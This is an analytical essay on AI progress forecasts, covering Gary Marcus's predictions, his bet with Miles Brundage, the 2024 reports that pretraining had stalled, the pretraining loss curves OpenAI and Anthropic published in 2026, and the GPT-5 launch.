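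Marcus called this uncharitable. He said that only about two GPT-4 level models existed when he wrote, and that people were surprised to hear there would be many more. He added that practically everyone had thought GPT-5 was imminent, and he wanted credit for naming a standard that nobody then met. He also complained that the critic had invented a definition of profit and counted companies trying AI as having adopted it.

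Marcus has a good case on profits. The critic counted the chipmaker Nvidia's profits, but "split seven to ten ways" plainly refers to the companies behind the seven to ten models. His case is weaker on the massive advance, because GPT-5 was only an example of a wider claim. Another participant proposed a version that would have been clearly correct, which was that nobody would release a model in 2024 that, because of larger pretraining, was as far ahead of GPT-4 as GPT-4 was of GPT-3. But that version covers only one stage of training, and it would have been true whatever o1 could do.

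For 2025, Marcus defined his terms better. He described a "GPT-5 level" model as a huge leap across the board, as judged by community consensus, and said there "could continue to be" none all year. He wrote this months before OpenAI released GPT-5 to a disappointed public, so he didn't adjust the definition to fit the result. But his prediction can't turn out false, because he only said what could happen, and nobody measures community consensus.

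In the rest of that item, which is the most informative part of any of the lists, Marcus expected models that, like o1, would be good at tasks for which companies can generate high-quality training data but only incrementally better than GPT-4 at others. The first half of this prediction describes 2025 well. The second half is doubtful but hard to test, because most benchmarks measure tasks that a computer can check.

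### "Diminishing returns"

In an interview with Hoffmann in *Not on the Best Path*, Marcus traces this phrase to his 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", in which he argued that scaling (training larger models on more data with more computing power) would not lead to AGI. At the end of 2024 he wrote that comments from industry insiders appeared to confirm his forecast that pure scaling "would eventually start to run out". A year later he wrote that many people would agree the field had reached diminishing returns.

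Taken literally, the claim was true before he made it. Writing in Fortune (2025), Marcus discusses the 2020 OpenAI paper that started much of the enthusiasm for scaling. The paper found that performance follows a power law, which for pretraining loss and computing power C has the form

loss = k × C^(−a)

With a = 0.05, for example, ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89. A loss of 3.0 falls to 2.67, then to 2.38, then to 2.12. The improvements are 0.33, 0.29 and 0.26, and each requires ten times as much computing power as the one before. The scaling law that Marcus was attacking therefore already implied diminishing returns, which were present throughout the years when models improved fastest.

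"Diminishing returns" could also mean that large pretraining runs have started to fall short of the power law. Training losses could refute that, but companies seldom publish them. Or it could mean that the best models have stopped improving, which was false in both 2024 and 2025. Readers often take the phrase to mean this last claim, while the evidence supports one of the others.

The forecast is hard to prove wrong because "eventually" sets no deadline and "pure" excludes gains from other sources, such as the reinforcement learning behind o1. Still, Marcus deserves credit for seeing early that larger pretraining runs wouldn't be enough. By his account in Fortune, the field was "absolutely furious" when he first said that scaling couldn't last. From then until GPT-4.5, models without reasoning training improved by only 6 ECI points a year, and companies have turned to other methods for much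 of their progress. But he underestimated how well those other methods would work.

### Weaknesses that persist

Marcus's prediction for 2025 that "Hallucinations will continue to haunt generative AI" was a safe one. It would have been wrong only if a company had released a model that almost never makes things up, and hardly anyone expected that within a year. Even Marcus's critic had called the 2024 version unambiguously correct.

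Hallucinations also remained a problem after 2025. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, from February 2026, a researcher asked Claude Code to reproduce an interactive web page about an economic model. The page worked but had too many factual errors to be usable. By July, the commentator Mowshowitz was calling Anthropic's Fable his "new trusted fact checker and copy editor" in *AI #176 Part 1*. He hadn't found earlier models worth the trouble for that job. Both reports fit the prediction, which would hold even if models made a tenth as many false statements as before.

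The prediction about agents has a similar problem. Marcus expected them to be "far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow use cases", but didn't specify how often a reliable agent may fail or how narrow a use must be. Agents advanced most visibly in programming in 2025. Programming could be considered a narrow use or a large part of the economy, so the same progress can be cited for or against his prediction.

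### Why sixteen out of seventeen says little about a stall

A correct forecast is evidence of a stall only if it was more likely to come true in a stall than under normal progress. Suppose hallucinations have a 99% chance of persisting through a year in which AI stalls and a 97% chance of persisting through a year of fast progress. If they persist, the odds of a stall are multiplied by 0.99/0.97, or 1.02. Sixteen such correct forecasts, if independent, multiply the odds by about 1.4, which raises a 50% probability of a stall to 58%.

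By contrast, a forecast that no model released in 2025 would beat o1's ECI score by 5 points might have a 95% chance of success in a stall and a 5% chance otherwise. A single success would then multiply the odds of a stall by 19, taking the same person from 50% to 95%. Marcus made no such forecast, and it would have failed by August, when GPT-5 scored 150.

Other people did make numerical predictions for 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives results for 421 people who answered a survey about the year.

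| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% (72% with o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24% with o3) | 40% | 40.7% |

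These people mostly expected fast progress, and progress was fast. They also expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. This was the same year for which Marcus scored sixteen out of seventeen. His forecasts and theirs were compatible, since a model can improve a great deal and still hallucinate, and a company can multiply its revenue and still lose money.

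Marcus was also right that AGI would not arrive in 2025, and he deserves some credit for predicting this in public against famous opponents. Elon Musk had guessed in 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. In *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, Marcus describes how he challenged that forecast on X and an investor then offered to raise the bet to $10 million. But most people who followed the subject agreed with Marcus. During 2025, a prediction market copied on the page *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* put the chance that OpenAI's Sam Altman would be right about AGI by the end of the year at 10%.

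Optimists did worse. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of public forecasts, marks Musk's guess mostly false, along with a number of others. One of these gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems with a $1 million prize each, in 2025. According to De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, OpenAI released a proof of one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. A sceptic who had bet against the 2025 forecast would have won, but could easily have concluded, wrongly, that such results were far off.

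Forecasters score lower when they make harder predictions. The annual State of AI Report closes with about ten predictions, each with a named event or threshold and a deadline. Its record is 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That 48% hit rate is about half of Marcus's 94%, but a reader probably learns more from the report's record.

The same caution applies to the largest check of Marcus's record. davegoldblatt's *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* used Claude and ChatGPT to extract 2,218 testable claims from Marcus's newsletter and mark them against the evidence as of March 2026. Marcus did best on specific technical criticisms of AI systems. That is a good reason to listen to him about what is wrong with a current model, but it doesn't measure how well he forecasts the next one.

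### The bet with Miles Brundage

Marcus's best-worded prediction about AI capabilities for 2025 had both a number and a deadline: no single system would solve more than four of ten tasks by the end of the year. The tasks come from a bet he made on 30 December 2024 with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI.

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out the terms of the bet between Marcus and Brundage. If AI can perform at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Both have promised to donate their sums whoever wins, so only the choice of charity is at stake.

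A panel of judges, chosen by agreement, will decide the outcome. More than one system can do the tasks, but not ten completely separate ones. The judges should consider whether a task is feasible with modest resources, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has attempted it.

| Task | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, summarise it without spoilers or inventions, and answer questions about plot and motives | Open |
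| Read a new novel and reliably answer such questions, beyond the literal text | Probably met |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without obvious hallucinations | Close |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game in minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it | Open |
| Write cogent, persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Open |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or by talking to a non-expert | Not shown |
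| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human involvement | Probably not met |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human involvement | Probably not met |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries with little or no human involvement | Disputed |
| Convert arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | Probably met |

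These are rough judgements, some based on little evidence. At the end of 2025, *2025 in AI predictions* judged that AI could perhaps pass the reading task but not any four of the ten, so Marcus's prediction for that year was correct. It was also the likelier outcome beforehand, since the market's probability of more than four was 28%. Marcus proposed the film task in 2014, before the bet. He told Hoffmann that a model should be able to notice, as everyone in a cinema does, when a late twist overturns what the audience believed.

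For biographies, the main evidence is Mowshowitz's trust in Fable as a fact checker, which is encouraging but weak evidence about obituaries. On video games, one forecaster thought around the start of 2026 that AI could not yet play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old, but probably would by December. *Hurtling through 2026*, a check of capability forecasts from August, includes one relevant to books and screenplays. The goal was for AI to turn a one-paragraph prompt into an original text adventure with ten hours of play, as good as one of the forecaster's favourites. AI had clearly not reached that goal.

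The bet's programming task requires starting from plain language and writing code that is reliably free of bugs, which few human teams deliver. Mowshowitz describes someone who spent about $165,000 on Claude to port a program, work that he thought would have taken three years of top-level effort. But a port is a less strict task, because it starts from a working program and the programmer can test the new version against the old.

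The strongest evidence is in mathematics. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge got Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann Hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Lean's user community verified the result. For the bet's test of proof conversion, the judges would instead pick 20 papers from different areas that mostly rely on results already in formal libraries, and the system must convert all 20. A system that can write millions of lines of correct Lean should manage that, though one failure would be enough to lose.

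The same proof may not count as a Nobel-calibre discovery, though the problem is certainly important enough. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says that a week earlier forecasters still expected a solution in 2035. But Alpöge guided the models for months, which hardly counts as "little or no human involvement". De Toffoli and Duede also argue that a proof should give people insight and that the AI proofs don't, so the judges might not call the result paradigm-shifting. A more independent discovery in 2027 could settle the question.

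Brundage can miss two tasks and still win. If AI fails at the books and screenplays, it has to succeed at the other eight. If it had an independent 90% chance at each, he would win 43% of the time. The outcomes are surely correlated, which helps him, but 90% is generous for bug-free code. At odds of 10 to 1, he would need about a 91% chance of winning for the bet to be fair. In early 2025, forecasters on the site Metaculus gave him a 17% chance in *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*.

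I think Marcus is still the favourite to win the bet. But the bet is about a level of ability, and he could win even if AI solved seven of the ten tasks. AI could do perhaps one of them at the end of 2025, so winning that way would be poor evidence that progress had stalled.

### What Marcus said in the second half of 2026

In the autumn of 2026 Marcus wrote mostly about money and harm. The October and November headlines of his newsletter, *Marcus on AI*, deal with share prices, Anthropic's stock-market filing and attacks on banks by AI agents. In September he told PBS News that companies can't be left to regulate themselves on safety (*Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says*, 2026).

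On 13 November Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, revisited his 2023 warnings. Prices had fallen, competition had grown and profits remained elusive, much as he had predicted. He admitted that high valuations had lasted "a *lot* longer" than he expected. Three days later Marcus (2026), in *Game over, man*, announced that the bubble had apparently popped, with Oracle's shares down about 61% since he had declared a "peak bubble" in September 2025. That supports his prediction that people would remember 2025 as the peak, at least for Oracle. The industry as a whole seems to have peaked later, since by his own account Anthropic had been hoping for a $2 trillion valuation until shortly before his announcement.

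All of this is compatible with AI still improving. In the November post, Marcus mentions the argument that reliability is getting better and replies that it may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions invested. That claim is about returns on investment, and it could be right even if AI is improving rapidly.

He took the same position on the Riemann proof. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but no sign of AGI, because it needed a gifted mathematician, the Lean checker and a library of two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over years. He says he predicted in 2024 that such methods would help mathematics more than other fields. In December he told the GITEX conference in Dubai that AGI would not arrive in 2027 either (Anadolu Ajansı, *NYU profesöründen "2027'de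 yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*).

Marcus compares the proof to IBM's Deep Blue beating the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, a feat of brute force that led to little else. The comparison is weak in one respect, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while people also use Claude models to port software and check facts. His stronger argument is that few fields have a tool like Lean that can check whether a model is right. If models make similar gains in law or business strategy, where no program can check the answer, that will be evidence against his argument.

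## The late-2024 reports that larger training runs had stopped paying off

The insider comments that Marcus welcomed at the end of 2024 came from press reports that November. On 9 November The Information, a technology news site, reported on OpenAI's next large model, known internally as Orion. Employees who had tried it found that it improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and some thought it no more reliable at certain tasks, such as programming. Two days later Reuters reported that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and an early champion of scaling, thought the gains from larger pretraining had levelled off. On 13 November Bloomberg reported that Google's next Gemini had fallen short of internal hopes, and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus was late and had improved less than its size and cost seemed to justify.

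The companies had a basis for expecting more from larger runs. Before a big pretraining run, engineers can train a series of small models, fit a power law to their losses and extend the curve to the size they plan to build. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

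Orion could therefore have disappointed in two ways. Its loss could have been higher than the curve predicted, which would mean the scaling law had failed. Or its loss could have matched the prediction while the model was less useful than people had hoped. In that case the law would still have held, but a given fall in loss would have improved the model's usefulness less than before. The reports didn't establish which had happened.

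The claim soon grew broader. Hürriyet Daily News' *Is artificial intelligence’s meteoric rise beginning to slow?* begins with insiders who doubt that more data and computing power will keep producing gains at the same speed. A sentence later, it says of AI models in general that "performance improvements are showing signs of plateauing". Marcus, whom the article quotes, used the news to criticize the share prices of AI companies, which he said rested on the fantasy that scaled-up language models would become AGI. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at Hugging Face, said that the "bigger is better" approach was bound to reach a limit. Scott Stevenson, who runs the legal-AI firm Spellbook, blamed some companies for relying too much on feeding in more text.

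OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted "There is no wall" on 14 November, without explaining. He could have been denying the Orion reports or hinting that OpenAI had found another way to improve its models, and the company announced o3 five weeks later. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that if you eyeball how fast capabilities are rising, human-level AI by 2026 or 2027 looks plausible. Luccioni and Stevenson were talking about what goes into a model, while Amodei was talking about what models can do, so all three could have been right.

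The claim that capability had plateaued is easy to check. When the reports came out, o1-mini held the ECI record with 136.4. A year later, on 18 November 2025, Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.1 in Epoch AI's table. The gain of almost 17 points was a little above the normal pace. Epoch AI later dated a speed-up in the index to April 2024, before any of the reports. The claim about training runs took longer to check because it required figures that companies kept secret.

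### The losses OpenAI published in 2026

OpenAI's chief scientist released some of them on 22 November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most AI methods merely harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process: training a program to compress a very large body of data. Compressing and predicting are equivalent because a good predictor can give short codes to likely tokens and long codes to unlikely ones. If a model gives the next token a probability p, the ideal code is −log₂ p bits long. Dividing the loss by ln 2 (about 0.693) therefore gives the average number of bits per token.

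OpenAI measured the losses on a fixed set of code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values, and the other columns below are calculated from them. The typical probability is e to the power of minus the loss, which is a kind of average of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens.

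| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it | Typical probability of the correct token | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | 37% | 1.43 |
| 0.91 | GPT-4 | 40% | 1.31 |
| 0.76 | First groundbreaking results in mathematics | 47% | 1.10 |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Further transformative capabilities, expected | 50% to 51% | 0.98 to 1.01 |

The differences in loss look tiny for models so far apart in ability. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 means the same code compresses into 16% less space. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss (post reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

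*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the series, which covers 13 models since GPT-3.5. The fit leaves out an internal model that also appears on OpenAI's chart. The lines meet in February 2026. The loss falls by about 0.022 a year before that date and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. In the table's terms, the typical probability of the correct token grew by about 2% of its value each year before the change and about 17% after it.

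Even the slow rate overstates progress after GPT-4. The fitted line falls by a total of about 0.08 from 2022 to February 2026, but GPT-4 was already 0.08 below GPT-3.5 by March 2023. Mowshowitz reads the chart the same way and finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out 33 months later. So the people who told reporters in 2024 that something was wrong with pretraining at OpenAI were at least partly right.

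Over those 33 months, however, OpenAI's ECI score rose 28 points, from 125.8 to 153.8. An investor who saw only the company's secret loss chart would have missed that gain.

### Two routes from GPT-4o

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and o3 two months later. Both can be compared with GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model from May 2024, and they represent two ways of improving on it.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives GPT-4o and o3 roughly the same pretraining loss but ECI capability scores of 127 and 149. Other sets of ECI scores put the models at 128.3 and 147.1, so the gap is between 19 and 22 points. At the frontier's pace of 14 points a year, a gain of that size would take at least 16 months. OpenAI made it in 11 months without better pretraining. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

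| Model | How it differs from GPT-4o | Pretraining loss compared with GPT-4o | ECI gain over GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (Orion) | Larger pretraining run, no reasoning training | Lower | About 9 points |
| o3 | Reasoning training, longer work on each answer | About the same | 19 to 22 points |

OpenAI probably built o3 on the pretrained model behind GPT-4o, in which case their pretraining losses would match. That would make the comparison more useful, because it would be close to an experiment that holds pretraining fixed and changes everything after it. But the comparison can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of spending more time on each answer, and the index favours the kinds of tasks where reasoning models gain most.

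The row for GPT-4.5 counts against the strong form of the 2024 claim. Mowshowitz treats the model as the exception to the flat stretch and puts its loss close to that of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released 14 months later. The larger run had therefore reduced loss, the measure that pretraining directly improves. It had also produced a more capable model. GPT-4.5 scored about 12 ECI points above GPT-4, compared with a gain of about 7 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, although the larger gain took nearly twice as long.

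But before GPT-4.5 was released, the reasoning model o1 had already scored 5 points higher, and GPT-4.5 was expensive to run. A larger training run was a poor investment in early 2025 if the same money could buy more capability through reinforcement learning. A company could sensibly change course for that reason, and the change would look to disappointed employees much like a failure of scaling.

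Whether GPT-4.5 fell short of OpenAI's own scaling curve is unknown, because the company has published neither its forecast nor the computation used for each model. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis instead of the date. This would help a great deal, because a chart by date would show the same flat line for a company that trained models of the same size for three years as for one that made its runs ten times larger without any improvement, and only the second company would have found that larger runs don't help.

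### Why the loss fell so quickly in 2026

The most ordinary explanation is that OpenAI fell behind on pretraining and then caught up. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, calls this the null hypothesis to beat. By this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it finished a model called Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The pretraining behind GPT-6.2 Astra came another five or six months later. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three or four months, so OpenAI had time to fix the original problems, apply the accumulated improvements and scale up once or twice on computers it already had.

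A rough calculation supports this. With the power law from the discussion of Marcus's forecasts, and its exponent of 0.05, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 takes

(0.91 / 0.76)^(1/0.05) = 1.197^20 ≈ 37

times as much effective computation, meaning computation after allowing for better methods. If hardware contributes a factor of 2.5 a year and better methods a factor of six, the two estimates used earlier, effective computation grows 15-fold a year. A 37-fold increase then takes about 16 months. Real loss curves have a floor, which raises the requirement. If 0.40 of the loss were unavoidable, the increase would have to be about 1,000-fold, or a little over two and a half years' worth. OpenAI had more than three and a half years between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 Astra. On these admittedly loose assumptions, the whole fall since GPT-4 fits within normal progress, and only its timing is odd.

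GPT-4.5 is a problem for gw's account because OpenAI did scale up pretraining for it. The account still holds if OpenAI couldn't use GPT-4.5 as a practical base for later models. GPT-5.2's loss was back near GPT-4's, so OpenAI evidently didn't build GPT-5.2 directly on GPT-4.5.

According to overfeed.news, OpenAI thinks a similar burst of fundamental advances in pretraining is possible as soon as 2027, which implies that it regards 2026 as the first. Lorica adds that OpenAI's Pachocki expects AI to contribute to those discoveries. If AI is already speeding up research, the rapid progress could last. Mowshowitz sees the data as further evidence that progress is accelerating.

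These explanations imply different results for 2027. A company that is catching up should slow down once it has used its backlog of ideas and idle computers, while a lasting speed-up in research should keep the loss falling quickly. The loss would take five or six months to fall from 0.76 to between 0.68 and 0.70 at 0.156 a year, and about three years at the old rate. Reaching that range within 2027 would therefore favour a lasting speed-up, unless the backlog is larger than gw supposes.

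An experiment by Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, suggests that OpenAI could have saved up improvements in its training data. For the years 2019 to 2025, they took each year's public recipe for building a model and each year's public collection of training text, and trained small models on combinations of the two. They couldn't compare losses fairly because the training texts differed, so they used ten relatively easy benchmarks instead. By 2025, better data had reduced the computation needed for a given result 12-fold, and better recipes 3.7-fold.

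This gives some support to the worry in 2024 that companies would run out of text. If most progress comes from data, a shortage of it matters more than a lack of clever designs. But much of the improvement Patel and Han measured came from choosing text better as well as collecting more of it, and they have no particular reason to think that model-generated synthetic data has failed to fill the gap. Their models were also far smaller than commercial ones. Small models have little capacity to spare, so careful selection of text probably helps them more. For large models, better recipes may help mainly by making a huge training run work at all, which can't be tested with small models.

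The break could also be partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this. Mowshowitz himself doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. The small set is less of a problem than it sounds because all 13 models predict the same code. If that code happens to be unusually easy, it is easy for all of them, so the differences between models change little.

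OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for the change. Suppose the new method splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens. If a model predicts the code exactly as well as before, the same total loss is divided among fewer tokens, so its loss per token rises from 0.91 to 0.96. Failing to correct for this would hide real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, making that part of the chart look too flat. It wouldn't produce the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokens again.

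The choice of code as the test material could matter more. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training text as one of the dull decisions that still bring companies gains. A company that raised that share in 2026, because its customers mostly wanted programming agents, would see its loss on code fall faster than its loss on novels or case law. Nobody outside OpenAI can check for this effect without seeing the losses on other kinds of text.

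The size of the break is also uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted. The steep part of the line covers only about nine months, and the date of the break was estimated from the same data. But even the low end of that range is a large change and hard to explain away entirely.

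### Anthropic's curve

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic published its own loss curve, in Kaplan's reply to Pachocki. The two companies used different test data, so each curve shows only that company's own progress. According to Techkoll, METR's reading is that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks the difference may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling.

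The continued fall in Anthropic's curve is the best evidence against a general wall in pretraining. Bloomberg had reported in November 2024 that larger models at both OpenAI and Anthropic were disappointing. If a shared limit, such as a lack of text, had been responsible, both curves should have flattened. Anthropic's didn't, which favours gw's view that the trouble was specific to OpenAI. It isn't proof, because this curve is also plotted against date, and Anthropic may have had to spend more and more on each step.

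Comparing the two companies' capability scores makes loss look like an even worse guide to these years. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread with comments running into 2026, nostalgebraist separates the ECI records by company and finds that OpenAI's models, whose loss was flat, began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's, whose loss was falling, did so only in late 2025.

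Kaplan is cautious about loss because it leaves out the effect of reinforcement learning. According to Techkoll, he says that large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains on measures such as the ECI with almost no change in loss. OpenAI similarly concedes, according to overfeed.news, that letting a model reason in writing doesn't lower its perplexity.

The two chief scientists were mainly discussing safety. Pachocki had proposed that companies agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and wait at each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Lorica summarises two of Anthropic's objections to a limit on pretraining. It would give companies a reason to push reinforcement learning harder, which has its own alignment problems, and they could use the wait to find better training methods. Both objections also apply to forecasts of a stall.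 When one input stops growing, people put more effort into the others. The progress they make in the meantime can then appear all at once, as it can after a pause on releases.

### Why the capability indices show no break

If better pretraining makes better models, a sevenfold change in its pace should also appear in other measures of capability. Techkoll reports that METR found no trend break at the corresponding time in the ECI or in its own composite score, the METR Capability Index (MCI). OpenAI's models alone also show little sign of one. They gained about 6 ECI points in the six months between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.3 Codex in February 2026. GPT-6 Astra added about 10 more within eight months. The rate rose from roughly 12 points a year to roughly 15, a difference far too small to trust over such short periods.

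On 5 December three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, offered a possible explanation in a research note, a format that METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports. They suggest that models differ both in how well the base model predicts the next token, which the loss measures, and in how effectively the model uses a large number of output tokens, for example to plan, try something, notice a mistake and start again. The ECI and MCI let models use output tokens flexibly, so both abilities raise a model's score. The researchers think the balance between the two has varied over time across OpenAI's models.

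Invented numbers show how this could produce a steady total:

| | Points from better prediction | Points from better use of output tokens | Total gain in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the break | 1.5 | 12.5 | 14 |
| After the break | 10.5 | 3.5 | 14 |

The contribution of pretraining rises sevenfold here, and the index doesn't show any change. The weak point is that the contribution of reinforcement learning has to shrink by the right amount at the right time. It might shrink because a company has limited researchers and chips, and any it moves to pretraining are no longer available for reinforcement learning. The first years of reasoning training may also have captured the easiest gains. But neither reason explains why the two changes should cancel exactly.

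That explanation may not be needed. Several companies have set the ECI frontier, and Anthropic, whose loss changed less, held the record for much of 2026. The slope estimated from nine months of scores also has a standard error of about 4 points a year, so a rise from 14 to 18 or 20 points a year could easily go undetected.

Testers could check METR's idea by giving old and new OpenAI models the same problems and making them answer immediately, without reasoning first. If the idea is right, scores should stay nearly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 and then rise steeply.

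### Matching the evidence to the claim

The size of pretraining runs is only one input to AI models, so evidence about it doesn't settle how fast the models are improving. In 2024 people inferred from it that models were levelling off, but capability rose 28 points while the loss at OpenAI stayed flat. In 2026 someone could have inferred from it that models were improving seven times as fast, but capability has so far risen at about the usual speed despite the steep fall in loss.

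A fair test of the original claim in November 2024 would have needed two separate forecasts. The first, about pretraining, would say that the next model trained with, for example, ten times GPT-4's computation will have a higher loss than the company's scaling curve predicts, measured on a named text with a fixed way of counting tokens. A company could have checked this within months, but outsiders still can't. The second, about capability, might say that no model released in the following year will beat o1-mini's ECI score by more than 7 points, about half a year's normal gain. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 144.6 in Epoch AI's table, would have proved the second forecast wrong by the end of March 2025.

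Information about an input such as pretraining can still help a forecast if the forecaster says how the output depends on it. Raschka argues that pretraining gives a model its knowledge and that later stages only teach the model to use it. If so, reinforcement learning might have run out of knowledge to draw on after a few more years of flat pretraining, and the pessimists of 2024 would have been right but too early. Because OpenAI returned to pretraining in 2026, we can no longer tell from its models how long reinforcement learning would have kept improving them without better pretraining.

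## The disappointment over GPT-5 in August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, nine months after the reports about Orion. People had waited almost two and a half years for a successor to GPT-4, and Sam Altman had said the new model scared him. At launch he told Fortune (2025) that scaling laws "absolutely" still held.

OpenAI removed its older models from ChatGPT the same day, without warning. According to Platformer, a technology newsletter, this set off the largest user backlash in the company's history. More than 4,000 people signed a petition for the return of GPT-4o, and OpenAI brought it back. *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) reports Altman's apology.

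Many journalists took GPT-5's disappointing launch as a possible sign that AI progress was slowing. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* collects examples: New Scientist wrote that the model's modest gains suggested a slowdown, and the Financial Times asked whether AI was hitting a wall. Gary Marcus called the model underwhelming. Two days after the release, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". A sell-off in technology shares followed. Lichtenberg (2025), in *‘It’s almost tragic’*, links the sell-off to GPT-5 and to an MIT survey in which 95% of corporate AI pilots had failed.

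### Newport's argument and his prediction

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, gave the fullest argument for a stall in *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, which the New Yorker published on 12 August. He argued that GPT-3 and GPT-4 had improved so much because OpenAI pretrained larger models on more text. When this worked less well for Orion, companies turned to post-training, which includes reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Newport compared pretraining to building a car and post-training to souping one up, which can do a lot for a Camry but won't turn it into a Ferrari.

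He accepted that GPT-5 wrote better code, but he thought the gains were narrow, like those of a software update. He also doubted that reasoning benchmarks measure reasoning. Apple researchers had found that reasoning models' success rate fell to zero once puzzles became complex enough.

Newport predicts that AI tools will make "steady but gradual advances" over "the next few years". He expects many people to use AI regularly but for limited purposes, such as looking things up or summarising a report. Programming and academia will change dramatically, and a few occupations, such as voice acting, might almost disappear. But AI may not massively disrupt the job market, and superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) may come to seem an unserious idea.

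The passage begins with "If these moderate views of A.I. are right", so Newport doesn't quite commit to it. He also doesn't quantify "gradual" or say when "the next few years" end. He came closest to a deadline in a radio interview that WUSF (2025) carried later that month, when he said a slowdown was good news for people worried about "the next five years".

His headline and his blog post about the article, *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, are both bolder than the prediction. In the post, he asks whether today's AI is "basically as good as it's going to be for a while", which would not be true if AI made steady advances.

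### A small step or a large one

GPT-5 took first place on the ECI with a score of 150. The size of that advance depends on which model it is compared with. The 2025 scores come from Epoch AI's page on the model, *GPT-5*, and the older scores are the ones used earlier.

| Compared with | Released | ECI | GPT-5's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 147 | 3 |
| o3-pro (OpenAI) | June 2025 | 147 | 3 |
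| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | June 2025 | 145 | 5 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | May 2024 | 128 | 22 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 126 | 24 |

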